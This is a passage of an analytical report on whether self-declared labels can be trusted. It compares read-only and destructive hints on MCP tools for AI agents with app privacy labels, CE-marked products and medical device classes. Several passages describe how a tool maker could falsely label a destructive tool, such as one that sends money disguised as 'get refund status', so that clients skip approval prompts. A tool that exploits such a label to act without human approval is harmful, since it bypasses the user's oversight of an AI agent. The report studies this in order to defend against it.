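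Two people labelled a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' labels. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and their labels matched the models' on 51 of those. On the other five, the models' labels were stricter. For example, one treated renaming a project as destructive.

The researchers estimate that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval: 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, and that 20% (6% to 44%) have only the label. A tool in the first group does not necessarily have a false label, because its maker may have set no hints.

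Yao and colleagues calculated that 5.4% of destructive tools would still run without approval if every client asked for approval for all tools except those labelled read-only or non-destructive. Although they calculated it for another purpose, this figure is in effect the share of these destructive tools that were falsely labelled as safe and had no reliable confirmation on the server.

That share is probably too low for destructive tools in general. The program used the destructive label as one of its reasons for flagging a tool, so it was more likely to flag tools with correct labels. The researchers also listed every tool in 40 repositories and found that the program had not flagged 83% of the destructive ones. Adding these raised the share to at least 10.6%. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers assumed that tools the program never found had no hints.

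So makers had declared roughly one in ten destructive tools, or more, to be safe. Some may only have read the rules differently, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message, moving money and running arbitrary commands as destructive, which is broader than the standard's contrast between destructive and additive changes. If the maker of the shop's refund tool had read the standard literally and set the destructive hint to false, they would count that as an error. Wrongly labelling the same tool read-only would be harder to excuse, but the published total combines both kinds of error.

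Even if the 10.6% figure were firm, the shop could not use it alone to judge how far to trust a label that declares a tool safe, because that also depends on how many harmless tools carry the same label. In the 40 repositories, 319 of 1,519 tools were destructive, about one in five. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tools are destructive and 20 of those are labelled safe. If 400 harmless tools are also labelled safe, 20 of the 420 labels are false, or about 5%. If only 100 harmless tools are labelled safe, 20 of the 120 labels are false, or about 17%.

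To test the labels directly, researchers could sample a few hundred tools with a read-only hint, run each against a test account and compare the stored data before and after. They could also read the code to catch some effects that the test runs missed. This project would be much smaller than the studies above, and it would measure the risk that clients take when they skip a prompt for a tool labeled read-only.

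### What happened with privacy labels

App makers have a longer record of labelling their own software. Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and Google added its Data Safety section in 2022. In both stores, the maker fills in a form about what data an app collects and how it uses them, and the store shows the answers to users. Apple stated that it had not verified the answers, and Google holds makers responsible for their accuracy. A privacy label informs a person and doesn't switch off a prompt as a read-only hint can, but its maker also describes its own software under someone else's definitions.

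*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared Apple's privacy labels with what apps did. The system ran each app on an iPhone for three minutes, pressed its buttons automatically, recorded the data that it sent over the internet and inferred the purpose. Of the 5,102 apps tested, 3,423 (67%) had faulty labels. The labels of 3,281 apps left out data that the app collected, 1,628 gave a wrong purpose and 677 gave an incomplete list of purposes. Some labels had several of these faults.

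The researchers chose apps that used sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% figure does not represent the whole store. This selection raises the figure, but the errors the system missed lower it. In a check against manual testing, 89% of the system's alarms were right, but it found only 61% of the errors, partly because many apps required a login.

*Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.1 million apps in Google's store with at least 1,000 downloads. In May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline, 46.8% of them had a label. Of the 15,000 most popular apps whose makers declared that they shared no data, 42% contained an advertising or analytics library, which is ready-made code from another company. A library's presence does not prove that an app shares data with a third party under Google's definitions, but it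 is unlikely that the makers of so many popular apps all had a valid exemption.

Makers also declared too much. In the same data, 11.5% of apps were labeled as collecting or sharing precise location, although they had no permission to read it. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden, 2024) also reports errors in both directions, based on a manual examination of 70 Android apps. Signal, a messaging app known for protecting privacy, declared too little, while Instagram declared too much.

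Other researchers compared the label with the maker's privacy policy. This takes less work than running the app, but it shows only whether two statements by the same company agree. Mozilla (2023), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, did this for the 20 most popular free and 20 most popular paid apps in Google's store. It rated 16 as poor, 15 as needing improvement and six as OK, and three had no form. A Google spokesperson told The Record, a news site, that Mozilla had conflated company-wide policies with labels for individual apps. The objection is reasonable, since a company may collect data on its website that its app never touches. Google's form also exempts data shared with "service providers", so a label can differ from the policy without breaking the rules.

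The same weakness affects a much larger and newer comparison. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps, collected in August and September 2025, and compared each policy with the app's label for 14 kinds of data. The two disagreed on 33% of the entries about collection and 31% of those about sharing, mostly because the label left out something in the policy. More than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch, but with 28 comparisons per app, a single misreading by the model can make an accurate label count as faulty. The disagreement on about a third of entries is more informative, and makers were still publishing these labels three years after Google introduced the form.

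### Ignorance and deceit

None of these researchers could say what share of the errors was deliberate, but there is plenty of evidence of honest confusion. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote to developers whose labels were inconsistent or had changed, received 889 usable replies and analysed 225 of them. Among the developers who wrote that they did not collect data, 41% had a label declaring that they did. Some did not know what the advertising code in their apps collected. Others thought they did not have to declare data collected by another company's code, although Google requires it. One company ticked the wrong box because its administrator didn't understand the word "ephemerally".

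These replies probably understate deceit, since a developer who had lied on the form had little reason to tell a researcher. Developers' changes to their labels are harder to dismiss. In less than a year, about 44,000 apps switched from declaring that they collected data to declaring that they didn't, and 45,000 switched the other way. If developers had mainly been hiding collection, most corrections would probably have been toward declaring it.

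Some makers of Apple apps had followed bad instructions. Xiao and colleagues found 18 companies that supplied code for other people's apps and published guidance on how to fill in Apple's label. In 14 cases, the guidance was incomplete, wrong or vague. The analytics company Flurry, for example, collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guidance did not tell the apps' makers to declare this. In games, 97% of the undeclared data went to third parties.

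Other cases look worse. The makers of 347 apps declared that data used for advertising served the app's functions, a purpose that users accept more readily. Xiao and colleagues suspected deception, though they thought some makers might carelessly count almost any use of data as a function. If all 347 declarations were deliberately false, they would account for about 10% of the apps with faulty labels, and some of the omissions could be deliberate too. Appy Pie, which builds apps for small businesses, produced 15 of the apps with faulty labels. All 15 were labeled as collecting no data, although their own privacy policies disclosed some collection.

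An MCP tool's maker usually has less excuse for not knowing what the tool does, because it wrote the function that the label describes. But the refund tool may pass the request to a payment company whose system sends an email, updates a fraud score or reverses a loyalty bonus, and the tool's maker may know no more about this than a game developer knows about an advertising library. The definitions of the hints also leave at least as much room for honest disagreement as Google's form does.

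Some of the false privacy labels were deliberate overstatements. Developers told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google checked for undeclared data collection, but not for declared collection that never happened. One concluded that "it is safe to declare all possible data collected". Another declared data that the app did not collect, because Google would not otherwise publish the app. If a platform rejected tool labels only for being too mild, makers would likewise mark harmless tools as destructive, and the shop's staff would again have to approve hundreds of order lookups a day.

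## Errors in self-declared medical devices and CE-marked products

Apple and Google have collected privacy labels for only a few years. The European Union has let manufacturers declare their own compliance for most household electrical goods under a law that dates from 1973, and for low-risk medical devices since the 1990s. Researchers, authorities and testing companies have checked many of these products and reported failure rates from about a fifth to more than four-fifths. The rates differ partly because they chose products differently and counted different errors.

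A maker commits a *scope error* if it wrongly treats a product as outside the rules, for instance by selling a contraception app as a diary. It commits a *class error* if it accepts that the rules apply but declares too low a class, such as class I for an app that calculates doses of a blood thinner. It makes a *false performance claim* if the class is right but the product doesn't do what the maker states, as when a thermometer reads two degrees low.

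A false read-only hint is both a class error and a false performance claim, because it lets the client skip the approval prompt and misstates what the tool does. Scope errors do less harm with tools than with devices because MCP's defaults for unlabelled tools are cautious.

### Scope and class errors

Most of the published numbers concern false performance claims. The Dutch team that classified health apps came closest to counting scope errors when it looked for CE markings, but it could not examine the contents of every app. *Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020) reports that under the old directive most standalone software was either in class I or not treated as a device, but it does not estimate how much was misclassified.

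According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of its device rules, doubts about borderline products and risk classes helped fragment the market under the old directives. National authorities tried to settle such cases through voluntary working groups and non-binding guidance, but the Commission judged these too weak to enforce a high level of patient safety.

Errors in declared risk class are hard to count because whoever counts them must first know the correct class. Keutzer and Simonsson give the example of software that uses a patient's history and test results to rank treatments for a doctor. Someone who reads Rule 11 on its own could put it in class III, since a wrong ranking might kill the patient. The EU's official guidance puts it in class IIa, two classes lower. Whether a maker who declared class IIa made an error therefore depends on which reading is used.

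An authority could still measure classification errors fairly cheaply. It could draw 200 class I software products at random from its register and demand the makers' technical files, which the Dutch assessors could not do. Two teams could then classify each product independently. If both teams put a product in the same higher class, the maker has probably made an error. If the teams disagree, the rule is probably unclear.

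### COVID-19 antigen tests

The best evidence on false performance claims comes from the pandemic. Under the EU directive then in force, makers could certify their own COVID-19 antigen tests for professional use. Before a maker could sell a self-test, a notified body had to review studies of lay users, but national authorities could waive this requirement. Hundreds of tests reached the European market, and nearly all their makers claimed in the instructions that the tests detected more than 90% of infections confirmed by laboratory PCR.

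Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues (2021) checked such claims for the German government in *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests*. The Paul Ehrlich Institute and the Robert Koch Institute led the evaluation, which ran from September 2020 to April 2021. The laboratories used a common panel of 50 samples, each mixed from up to ten swabs of infected people and containing from under a thousand to over 100 million genome copies of the virus per millilitre. They soaked up a measured drop of each sample with the test kit's swab, then followed the maker's instructions. Two technicians read each result independently. If they disagreed, the team counted the result as positive, which favoured the maker.

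To pass, a test had to detect at least 75% of the samples with the most virus, about a million copies per millilitre or more. That meant 14 of 18 samples, or 13 of 17 after the team had to replace part of the panel. This was a lenient standard, since people with that much virus are the easiest to detect and the most likely to infect others.

Of the 122 tests, 96 passed and 26 (21%) failed. Among those that passed, 58 detected all of the strongest samples. Two of the failures detected nothing. According to a 2022 correction to the article, two others showed a faint line for every sample, including the virus-free controls, so a positive result from them carried no information.

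The makers' claims look even worse against the whole panel, where even the tests that passed detected the virus in only 27 of the 50 samples on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the panel deliberately included more weak samples than a clinic would usually see. But the 26 tests that failed missed more than a quarter of the strongest samples, and the choice of patients cannot explain that. Scheiblauer and colleagues suspected that makers had tested their kits on few people or had picked people with a lot of virus.

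The share of bad tests on the whole market was probably higher than 21%. The laboratories chose tests from a government list of products eligible for public payment, which excluded any test whose maker couldn't document that it met minimum standards. The team also avoided testing the same kit twice under different brand names, so the figure is a share of distinct designs rather than of units on sale. It is based on one batch of each design and doesn't account for false positives.

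Germany took the failed tests off the payment list, so makers could still sell them but lost their largest customer. Germany had also set a minimum sensitivity, which the EU lacked at the time. Without that minimum, a maker could sell an insensitive test without breaking any specific limit, and an outside assessor would have had to invent a pass mark.

A new EU regulation on laboratory tests replaced the directive in May 2022. As Scheiblauer and colleagues described the plan in 2021, COVID-19 tests would move to class D, the highest risk class, where a notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical file. EU reference laboratories would test the product itself and check that batches were consistent, and the tests would have to meet common minimum requirements. If later tests turn out to be better, nobody will be able to credit the notified bodies alone, because the plan introduced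 their review, the laboratory checks and the minimum requirements together. The comparison is also complicated because, according to the Commission's evaluation, the transition periods for products already on sale still apply and the EU has extended them several times.

### Skin cancer apps

Some phone apps take a photograph of a mole and tell the user at once whether to worry. In the *BMJ* review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) looked for every study that had compared such an app with a biopsy, follow-up or a specialist's opinion. They found nine studies of six named apps. Two CE-marked apps, SkinVision and TeleSkin's skinScan, were still available, and their makers advertised them as a way to catch skin cancer early.

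The reviewers found no published, peer-reviewed study of skinScan. They first linked it to a poor result from a 2014 test of an app called SkinScan, but a correction two weeks later explained that SkinScan was an unrelated product, the predecessor of SkinVision.

In one test of 108 lesions, the original version of the SkinVision app rated only 26% of the cancerous or precancerous ones as high risk. A revised version that also asked the user about symptoms rated 80% as high risk and correctly cleared 78% of the harmless ones. Freeman and colleagues calculated that, with similar accuracy, the app would miss four melanoma cases in a group of 1,000 adults of whom 30 had melanoma, and would give more than 200 healthy people a false alarm.

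They expected the apps to perform worse in real use. In most of the studies, doctors or researchers had taken the photographs, usually of moles already considered suspicious. In one study, the app could not assess 45% of the images. The researchers excluded those images from the analysis, but a worried user at home can't do that.

The skin apps had weak evidence for their performance claims, and they may also have been in the wrong risk class. Freeman and colleagues wrote that smartphone apps were class I devices under the old directive, so no outside body had to inspect them before sale. That statement is too broad, because the Dutch assessors put many health apps above class I under the same directive. Freeman and colleagues did not check whether class I was correct for an app that judges moles.

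Critics concluded that the CE marking process did not adequately protect the public. In *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, Kyhlstedt (2022) compared each of their complaints with the text of the directive. The directive already required a sound clinical evaluation and trials under normal conditions of use. For a class I app, however, nobody outside the company read the evaluation, which Kyhlstedt considers the probable cause of the problems.

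The Medical Device Regulation moves most such apps into classes that require review by a notified body, and Kyhlstedt predicted that apps with these flaws would be unlikely to pass that review. Software approved under the old directive could stay on the market until May 2025, according to Kyhlstedt.

A later study, published after the reviewers had finished their search, reported that a new version of SkinVision caught 95% of cancerous and precancerous lesions. Freeman and colleagues doubted the figure, partly because the app had already flagged some of the melanomas in the study. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) then reported a test of SkinVision on a new set of 1,204 pigmented lesions, in which the app marked too many as suspect. A maker criticized for missed cancers has a reason to lower the threshold for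 flagging lesions, much as some app makers over-declared the data they collected.

### EU inspection campaigns

For most toys, lamps and chargers, the CE marking is based on the maker's own declaration. National authorities check some of these products after they go on sale, and sometimes several countries test the same type together. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), a notice from the US workplace safety agency, describes early campaigns on lamps and extension cords. *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*, a press release, describes a third campaign. In June, the European Commission reported on gas appliances (European Commission, 2026) and published results for radio-controlled toys (European Commission, 2026).

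| Products | Share that failed | What lay behind the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Portable lamps, from 2006 | 72% of 226 | Technical faults, which were serious in 74 lamps |
| Extension cords | About 83% of 210 | Safety and paperwork; 58% were unsafe enough for a sales ban or recall |
| Electronic products | 53% of 173 | Hazardous substances, and markings or documents in 41 cases |
| Radio-controlled toys, 2026 | 81% | 71 samples, of which 61 had failed checks outside the laboratory |
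| Gas appliances, 2026 | Two-thirds | Authorities ordered withdrawals, better documents and product changes |

These campaigns measure false claims of conformity, and they often count minor faults, such as a missing address, in the same total as dangerous ones, such as a live wire. Most of the toys that failed had problems that inspectors could find without a laboratory. The figures for serious faults are more useful, but they too are easy to misquote. OSHA wrote at one point that nearly half the lamps tested had serious hazards, but the actual count was 74 of 226, or about a third.

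Self-declaration may not explain every failure in the table. EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of a gas appliance before sale, yet two-thirds of the gas appliances failed the authorities' checks. Unless the sellers had skipped that step, these products failed despite outside review.

Authorities also choose which products to test. They picked lamps partly because lamps were cheap to buy and had already caused many alerts. The campaign's report warned that its results "do not give a dependable estimate" of the share of bad lamps on the market.

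A made-up market shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose shops sell 1,000 models of charger. Of these, 100 are very cheap models from unknown makers, and 60 of them are dangerous. Of the other 900, 90 are dangerous, so the market's true rate is 15%. Inspectors with money for 50 tests sensibly focus on the models they most suspect, testing 40 cheap ones and ten others. They find 24 dangerous chargers among the cheap models and one among the others. A newspaper could accurately report that half of the chargers tested were dangerous, but a reader who took this for the market's rate would be more than three times too high.

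The inspectors could calculate the true figure by weighting each group's rate by its share of the market, which gives 15% (60% of one-tenth plus 10% of nine-tenths). To do this, they would need to know how many models of each sort are on sale, and perhaps nobody has counted them.

LightingEurope (2025), the association of European lighting companies, surveyed 275 lighting products on online marketplaces, selected 36 of them based on risk and inspected their packaging. It found that 29 of the 36 (81%) lacked required information. The rate for all 275 could be anywhere from 11%, if the other 239 all had the required information, to 97%, if none of them did. The association has an interest in the result because its members compete with the sellers on those marketplaces.

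Failure rates depend as much on the type of product as on the choice of samples. The *CASP2021 Final Report* records that authorities in the EU's joint campaigns of 2021 tested 627 samples from five product groups, including electric toys, e-cigarettes and baby swings. The failure rate was below 20% in one group and above 80% in another, so an average across the five would be a poor guide to any particular product.

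In *Product safety baseline compliance research*, the UK regulator OPSS tried to measure a baseline compliance rate rather than look for bad products. Buyers collected 700 products from a fixed list of types between October 2021 and March 2022, half in shops and half online. 360 met every requirement, slightly more from shops (191) than from websites (169). The 49% that failed include products with labelling faults that would probably hurt nobody. The rate still applies only to the chosen types, not to everything on sale.

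### Surveys by the testing industry

In 2022 the TIC Council, the international association of companies that sell independent testing, had buyers pick 120 electrical products at random from shops in seven EU countries. According to *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an article by the Norwegian testing company Nemko, the products included well-known brands and carried CE marking but no sign of an outside check. A laboratory with no ties to the association tested them only against the safety clauses of European standards, such as those on overheating and insulation. It found that 85 failed and that 28 had faults that could cause fires or serious injury.

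The TIC Council's members chose the survey's question and would get the work if the EU made outside testing compulsory, but that doesn't make the laboratory's measurements wrong. The survey is better than the official campaigns in several respects, because it used random purchases and an unaffiliated laboratory and excluded paperwork.

The survey's main weakness is that it excluded every product showing a voluntary certificate, which EU makers who declare their own conformity can also pay for. This removed many of the more careful makers before testing began. The 71% failure rate therefore describes only self-declared products whose makers had not bought certification, and the rate for all self-declared products could be a good deal lower.

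The survey also had no certified products for comparison, so it doesn't show that outside testing works, although people often treat it as evidence that it does. To show that, the laboratory would have had to run the same tests on certified toasters and lamps, which might have failed 5% of the time or 50%.

BMTA, a British association for testing and measurement, reports that the share of products with dangerous faults rose from 17% in 2012 to 23% in 2022. Intertek (2023), a testing company, also concluded that the number of non-compliant products seemed to be rising. With 120 products, BMTA's increase of six percentage points could easily be chance, though the 15-point increase in all failures is less likely to be.

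### Why OSHA refused makers' declarations

American employers may use most electrical equipment only if an OSHA-recognised laboratory has approved it. The laboratory tests a sample before sale, then inspects each factory, typically two to four times a year. In 2008 the European Commission asked the United States to accept manufacturers' declarations for low-risk electrical products instead. It regarded the American rule as a barrier to trade and argued that European workers were at least as safe. OSHA asked the public for evidence, received 74 comments and refused in December 2010.

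OSHA gave several reasons for not relying on manufacturers' declarations. Under such a system, an authority finds a dangerous product only after people have started to use it, and the lamp and extension cord campaigns showed that many such products reached the market. Nobody checks whether the manufacturer's own laboratory is competent. The manufacturer profits from a favourable result, and no outsider visits the factory to check whether later units match the one that passed. OSHA also lacked the power to recall or ban products. It estimated that policing declarations would cost it $360 million a year, against about $1 million for supervising the laboratories.

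The cost comparison is lopsided because it covers only OSHA's budget. Manufacturers pay the laboratories under the existing system, and OSHA did not add those fees to its $1 million.

The testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) told OSHA that 45% of lighting products, 31% of appliances and 16% of information technology equipment failed when it first tested them. The Commission objected that makers send prototypes to a laboratory to find faults, and that under a system of self-declaration they would find and correct the same faults themselves. OSHA replied that the Commission had no data to support this. The objection still has force, because a prototype that fails and is then fixed does not show what the maker would have sold without outside testing. UL estimated that at least 20% of products would have gone on sale with faults, but did not explain how it reached that figure.

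The injury evidence was too weak to support either side. In 2005, equipment-related electrical accidents kept 0.87 of every 100,000 EU workers off work for more than three days. The American rate was 0.46, for absences of three days or more. OSHA called this a reason for caution but acknowledged that the two datasets used different categories and collection methods, and that neither counted injuries from noncompliant products. Commenters agreed that nobody had data that could compare the safety of equipment with and without outside approval.

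This gap decided the case because American law required OSHA to show with substantial evidence that a new system would give workers a high degree of protection. Without good data either way, OSHA kept the existing system. A European regulator under the same duty could have rejected a proposal for compulsory laboratories, and kept declarations, for the same lack of data. OSHA wrote that it was not calling the EU's system deficient for Europe's purposes.

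OSHA also explained why the United States accepts carmakers' own declarations. It said that a few large, well-known companies dominate the car industry and that recalls are very expensive for them, whereas electrical products come from many makers, some of them small, foreign and hard to find. By this reasoning, a shop has more reason to believe a refund tool's label if a large payment company wrote it than if an anonymous developer did. Most MCP servers seem to come from developers who are more like the makers of extension cords than like carmakers.

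### The missing comparison

Measuring what outside review adds requires testing similar self-declared and independently certified products in the same way. American, Canadian and Mexican regulators investigated phone and laptop chargers, and Health Canada's *Consensus paper* reports that every uncertified USB charger model they tested failed several tests. Models with only a CE marking did as badly as models with no mark. But the agencies chose to focus on uncertified chargers, because those caused more of the reported accidents, and the paper gives no separate results for certified ones. Some of the tests also went beyond existing standards, so a certified charger might have failed them too.

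Even a side-by-side test could overstate the benefit of certification, because makers who pay for it voluntarily are probably more careful to begin with, and their products might be safer even without it. A change in the law that requires outside review avoids this problem because it applies to careful and careless makers alike. The Medical Device Regulation was such a change, but Svempe wrote in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* (2024) that no data yet showed whether devices had become safer or recalls rarer.

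A directory of AI tools could test whether outside checks reduce labelling errors, a comparison that product regulators lack. If makers submitted 1,000 tools, the directory could pick 500 at random, have an outsider test their labels, and correct any errors before listing them. It would list the other 500 with their makers' labels. For safety, clients would ask for approval before every call to any of these tools during the trial. Six months later, a second team that didn't know which tools had been checked would test all 1,000. The difference between the two groups' error rates would show how much the outside check had reduced errors and how much of that reduction had lasted through six months of software updates.

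## What a maker gains by declaring a lower class

A maker that declares too low a class avoids paying for an outside review and can start selling sooner, but it may suffer a penalty if somebody notices. Leaving conscience and reputation aside for now, the false declaration pays when:

*saved cost of review + value of earlier or easier sales > chance of detection × penalty*

The penalty includes everything the maker loses if an authority or platform finds the error, including sales it has to stop. The same calculation applies wherever a maker's own statement determines whether anyone reviews the product, as with the self-assessed exemption in the EU's AI Act. An honest maker can also use it to see which reading of an ambiguous rule is cheaper.

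### A small software firm and a free tool

The numbers in the table below are invented, but the cost and length of the review are close to survey results for real devices. The firm has five employees. Its app belongs in class IIa and earns €5,000 a month after running costs. The tool cancels orders for online shops. It is free, but its maker hopes some shops will buy a paid plan.

| | Medical app declared as class I | Order-cancelling tool declared read-only |
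|---|---|---|
| Saved cost of review | €150,000 | €0 |
| Earlier or easier sales | €90,000 (18 months of earnings) | €1,000 (20 more customers at €50) |
| Chance of detection | 5% | 20% |
| Penalty | €600,000 | €200 (time to correct and resubmit) |
| Chance × penalty | €30,000 | €40 |
| Chance of detection that would deter | 40% | None |

The saved cost of review is the largest item in the maker's calculation. The 5% chance that an authority rejects the maker's reading of the rules assumes a one in ten chance that it inspects the app within five years, and an even chance that it rejects the reading if it does. An ambiguous rule makes rejection less likely. It probably also reduces the penalty, since a maker with a defensible reading may only have to get the certificate late.

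Cheaper reviews alone would not make it more profitable for the firm to declare honestly. If the review cost half as much, the chance of detection needed to deter the firm would fall from 40% to 27.5%, still far above 5%. Much larger fines would probably add little, because a firm that earns €60,000 a year would probably go bankrupt well before paying €600,000.

A tool's maker gains from declaring a lower class only because customers like a tool that runs without prompts. It doesn't avoid a review by doing so, since a correct label costs no more than a false one. If the only penalty is having to correct the label and resubmit, even certain detection wouldn't deter the maker. But if the platform removed the tool and the maker lost €10,000 in sales, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A platform can reach 10% fairly cheaply by running tools against test accounts.

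Two kinds of tool maker don't fit this example. A hobbyist who sells nothing has almost nothing to gain or lose, so the label depends on how careful the hobbyist is. A thief gains whatever the tool can steal, and can publish it again under another name after the tool is removed.

### The cost of certification

Estimates of what certification costs differ widely, mainly because people count different things. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed 152 device makers for the European Commission, with data up to October 2025. A maker usually needs a certificate for its quality management system, meaning the way it designs and produces devices, and for many devices also one for the product. The median total cost was €50,000 for a quality management certificate and €100,000 for a product certificate. The median fees charged by notified bodies were €32,500 and €50,000, respectively.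 Only about 50 makers answered these questions, and the costs they reported for a product certificate ranged from €15,000 to €1.3 million.

The European Commission's evaluation gives an average cost of €882,988 for makers' most recent quality system certificate, about ten times the average in the Austrian survey. The Commission understood this to include staff time, technical documentation and clinical data. Notified bodies' fees averaged only €48,968. *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reports a higher average fee of €136,981, but the association's members attributed 90% of their first-year costs to staff and only 7% to fees.

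Much of that staff time goes on work the law also requires in class I, such as compiling technical documentation and evaluating clinical evidence. An honest class I maker therefore saves the fees and the time spent answering the notified body's questions, but still has to do most of the paperwork. A maker who expects no inspection can skimp on the paperwork too. According to *MDD Class I*, a guide by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy for medical software makers, the documentation of class I firms ranged from "not too great" to "non-existent". In the Austrian survey, the median cost of a clinical evaluation was €10,000 in class I and €20,000 in class IIa, though only 15 makers gave a figure for class I.

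Certification also takes a long time. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), 51% of notified bodies reported that they typically needed 13 to 18 months to issue both certificates, and another 41% needed longer. Among makers, 54% reported more than 18 months. Both groups counted from the signing of the contract. Before that, 44% of makers spent six to twelve months preparing the application, and 42% then waited more than three months for a contract.

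For a small firm, the cost of maintaining certification may matter more than the initial cost. The median maintenance cost was €30,000 a year for each of the two certificates, which would take all of the €60,000 a year that the app in the example earns. An honest firm would probably withdraw the app. A firm that falsely declared a lower class would therefore gain everything the app earns, €300,000 over five years, and the chance of detection would have to reach 50% to deter it.

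OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, describes a family business in nearly this position. It had about five employees, made €30,000 to €80,000 a year and sold software that the new rules moved from class I to at least class IIa. OpenRegulatory estimated the added cost at €80,000 a year or more, and the firm removed the medical features. A researcher who ran a free app as a side project withdrew it. OpenRegulatory makes its money from such clients and doesn't name them, so the two cases only illustrate how the costs can affect small makers.

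The surveys suggest that these cases are not unusual. About 15% of the older devices in the Austrian survey were due to move up a class and need a notified body for the first time. Of the 152 makers, 73 had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021, and 46 of those said a main reason was that revenue did not justify the cost of approval under the new rules. But makers could choose several reasons, and 37 cited low sales and 14 cited products reaching the end of their life. The Commission concluded that nobody could yet credibly estimate how much the rules alone had reduced the supply of devices.

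### A deadline that rewarded class I

The change of rules in May 2021 made an early class I declaration especially valuable. Under the transition rules, a maker that had declared a device as class I before 26 May 2021 could go on selling it without a new certificate, even if the device now belonged in a higher class. This period originally ended in May 2024. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG (2024)), it now ends in December 2027 or December 2028 if the maker meets certain conditions, so an early declaration could allow more than seven years of sales without a new certificate. The European Commission attributes the extension to scarce capacity at notified bodies, unprepared makers and the risk of shortages.

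OpenRegulatory wrote its guide before the deadline, when many startups were asking how to get their software to market in time. It advised them to finish the product quickly and keep the intended use "as generic as possible", because they would not be able to change it later. They also could not substantially change the product until they had a new certificate, which is a serious restriction for software.

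This was legal for software that really was in class I under the old directive, as most medical apps in the Dutch study were. But a maker unsure whether its app belonged in class I or IIa could either sign a declaration that week or start a certification it could not finish in time.

### How makers lower the class

The easiest way to get a lower class is to reword the intended purpose. The maker of an app that calculates doses of a blood thinner could describe it as a diary for doses that a doctor has set. This misclassifies the app if it still calculates doses. If the maker also removes the calculation, the lower class is correct and patients face less risk from the software. OpenRegulatory reports that startups cut features to stay in class I, so a lower class doesn't by itself show that anyone has cheated.

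A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" is even easier to add, and it is accurate on a meditation app that makes no medical claims. It should have little legal effect on an app whose advertising promises to detect skin cancer, because an app's intended purpose in law also depends on its sales material. But it may still work there in practice, since an inspector screening hundreds of app-store descriptions could easily pass over an app that disclaims any medical use.

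Makers can also split a product into parts. The family business wrote a separate intended use for every feature and kept only the features that did not count as a medical device, and the authority's inspectors agreed to this. Such a split would be misleading if the maker put the dose calculation in a certified module but left the code that selects the patient's blood results in an uncertified one, because an error in the uncertified module could still produce a wrong dose.

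Splitting a tool usually makes the labels more accurate. Anthropic rejects a tool for its directory if it can both read and change data, and requires the maker to split it into separate tools. The shop's refund tool could become one that previews a refund and another that pays it, and only the second would need a prompt. A dishonest maker could still describe the second as "get refund status" and have it send the money.

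### What a low label buys a tool's maker

A read-only label most benefits makers whose customers use agents interactively and call the tool often. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. If such a developer has already turned the prompts off, the maker gains nothing from a false label.

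A maker usually loses little if a directory catches a false label before listing the tool. Hyunje_kim, for example, planned to correct the hints and resubmit after OpenAI's rejection. Removing a tool that shops already use would be a much heavier penalty, but the platform would first have to discover the error. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers test each tool only in the listings it selects for closer review. Neither check covers tools that users install from outside a directory.

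The refund tool's maker has a stronger reason to misdescribe it. Anthropic does not accept connectors that transfer money, so an honest description would probably keep the tool out of the directory. The family business was in a similar position, because declaring an honest class meant giving up its product's medical features. Makers have more to gain from lying when a platform bans a whole category of tools than when it lists them with a prompt.

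### Missing labels and excessive ones

Leaving the hints out is easiest for a maker who gains little from fewer prompts, because it takes no work and makes no claim that could turn out to be false. The standard's designers made hints optional to make servers easy to publish. Anthropic treats a missing hint as grounds for rejecting a listing, so makers who want one have a reason to include the hints.

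A maker can also label a harmless tool as destructive. Device makers have little reason to overstate their risk class, because a higher class would require them to get a certificate. Overstating a tool's risk only causes users some annoyance, and it protects the maker from blame if something goes wrong. Under Anthropic's criteria, read-only tools should carry the read-only hint, so labeling them as destructive is also a violation, but a reviewer looking for danger has less reason to object to it.

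Suppose the shop's agent looks up 300 orders and issues three refunds each day. With correct labels, staff see three prompts. If the lookup tool also carries the destructive hint, they see 303, which take about 25 minutes at five seconds each. Once staff approve prompts by habit, the refund tool's correct label no longer protects the shop. The shop bears most of that loss, even though the lookup tool maker's label caused it.

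### How much is strategy and how much is confusion

In the Austrian survey, 87 of the 152 makers had already obtained certificates under the new rules, and others withdrew products they could have tried to pass off as lower-risk. If makers followed the inequality strictly, few small firms would ever pay for certification. But the calculation omits hospitals that want to see a certificate, fear of being sued by an injured patient, and ordinary honesty. It shows when a maker would gain by declaring a lower class, but not how many makers do so.

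There is good evidence that some device makers are confused about classification. By February 2026, notified bodies had refused 85 applications at least partly because the maker had the wrong class or had misjudged whether its product was a device. These makers had submitted their products for review, so most were probably not trying to avoid it. The number is small compared with the roughly 32,000 applications received, but it excludes errors that a notified body and a maker resolved without a refusal.

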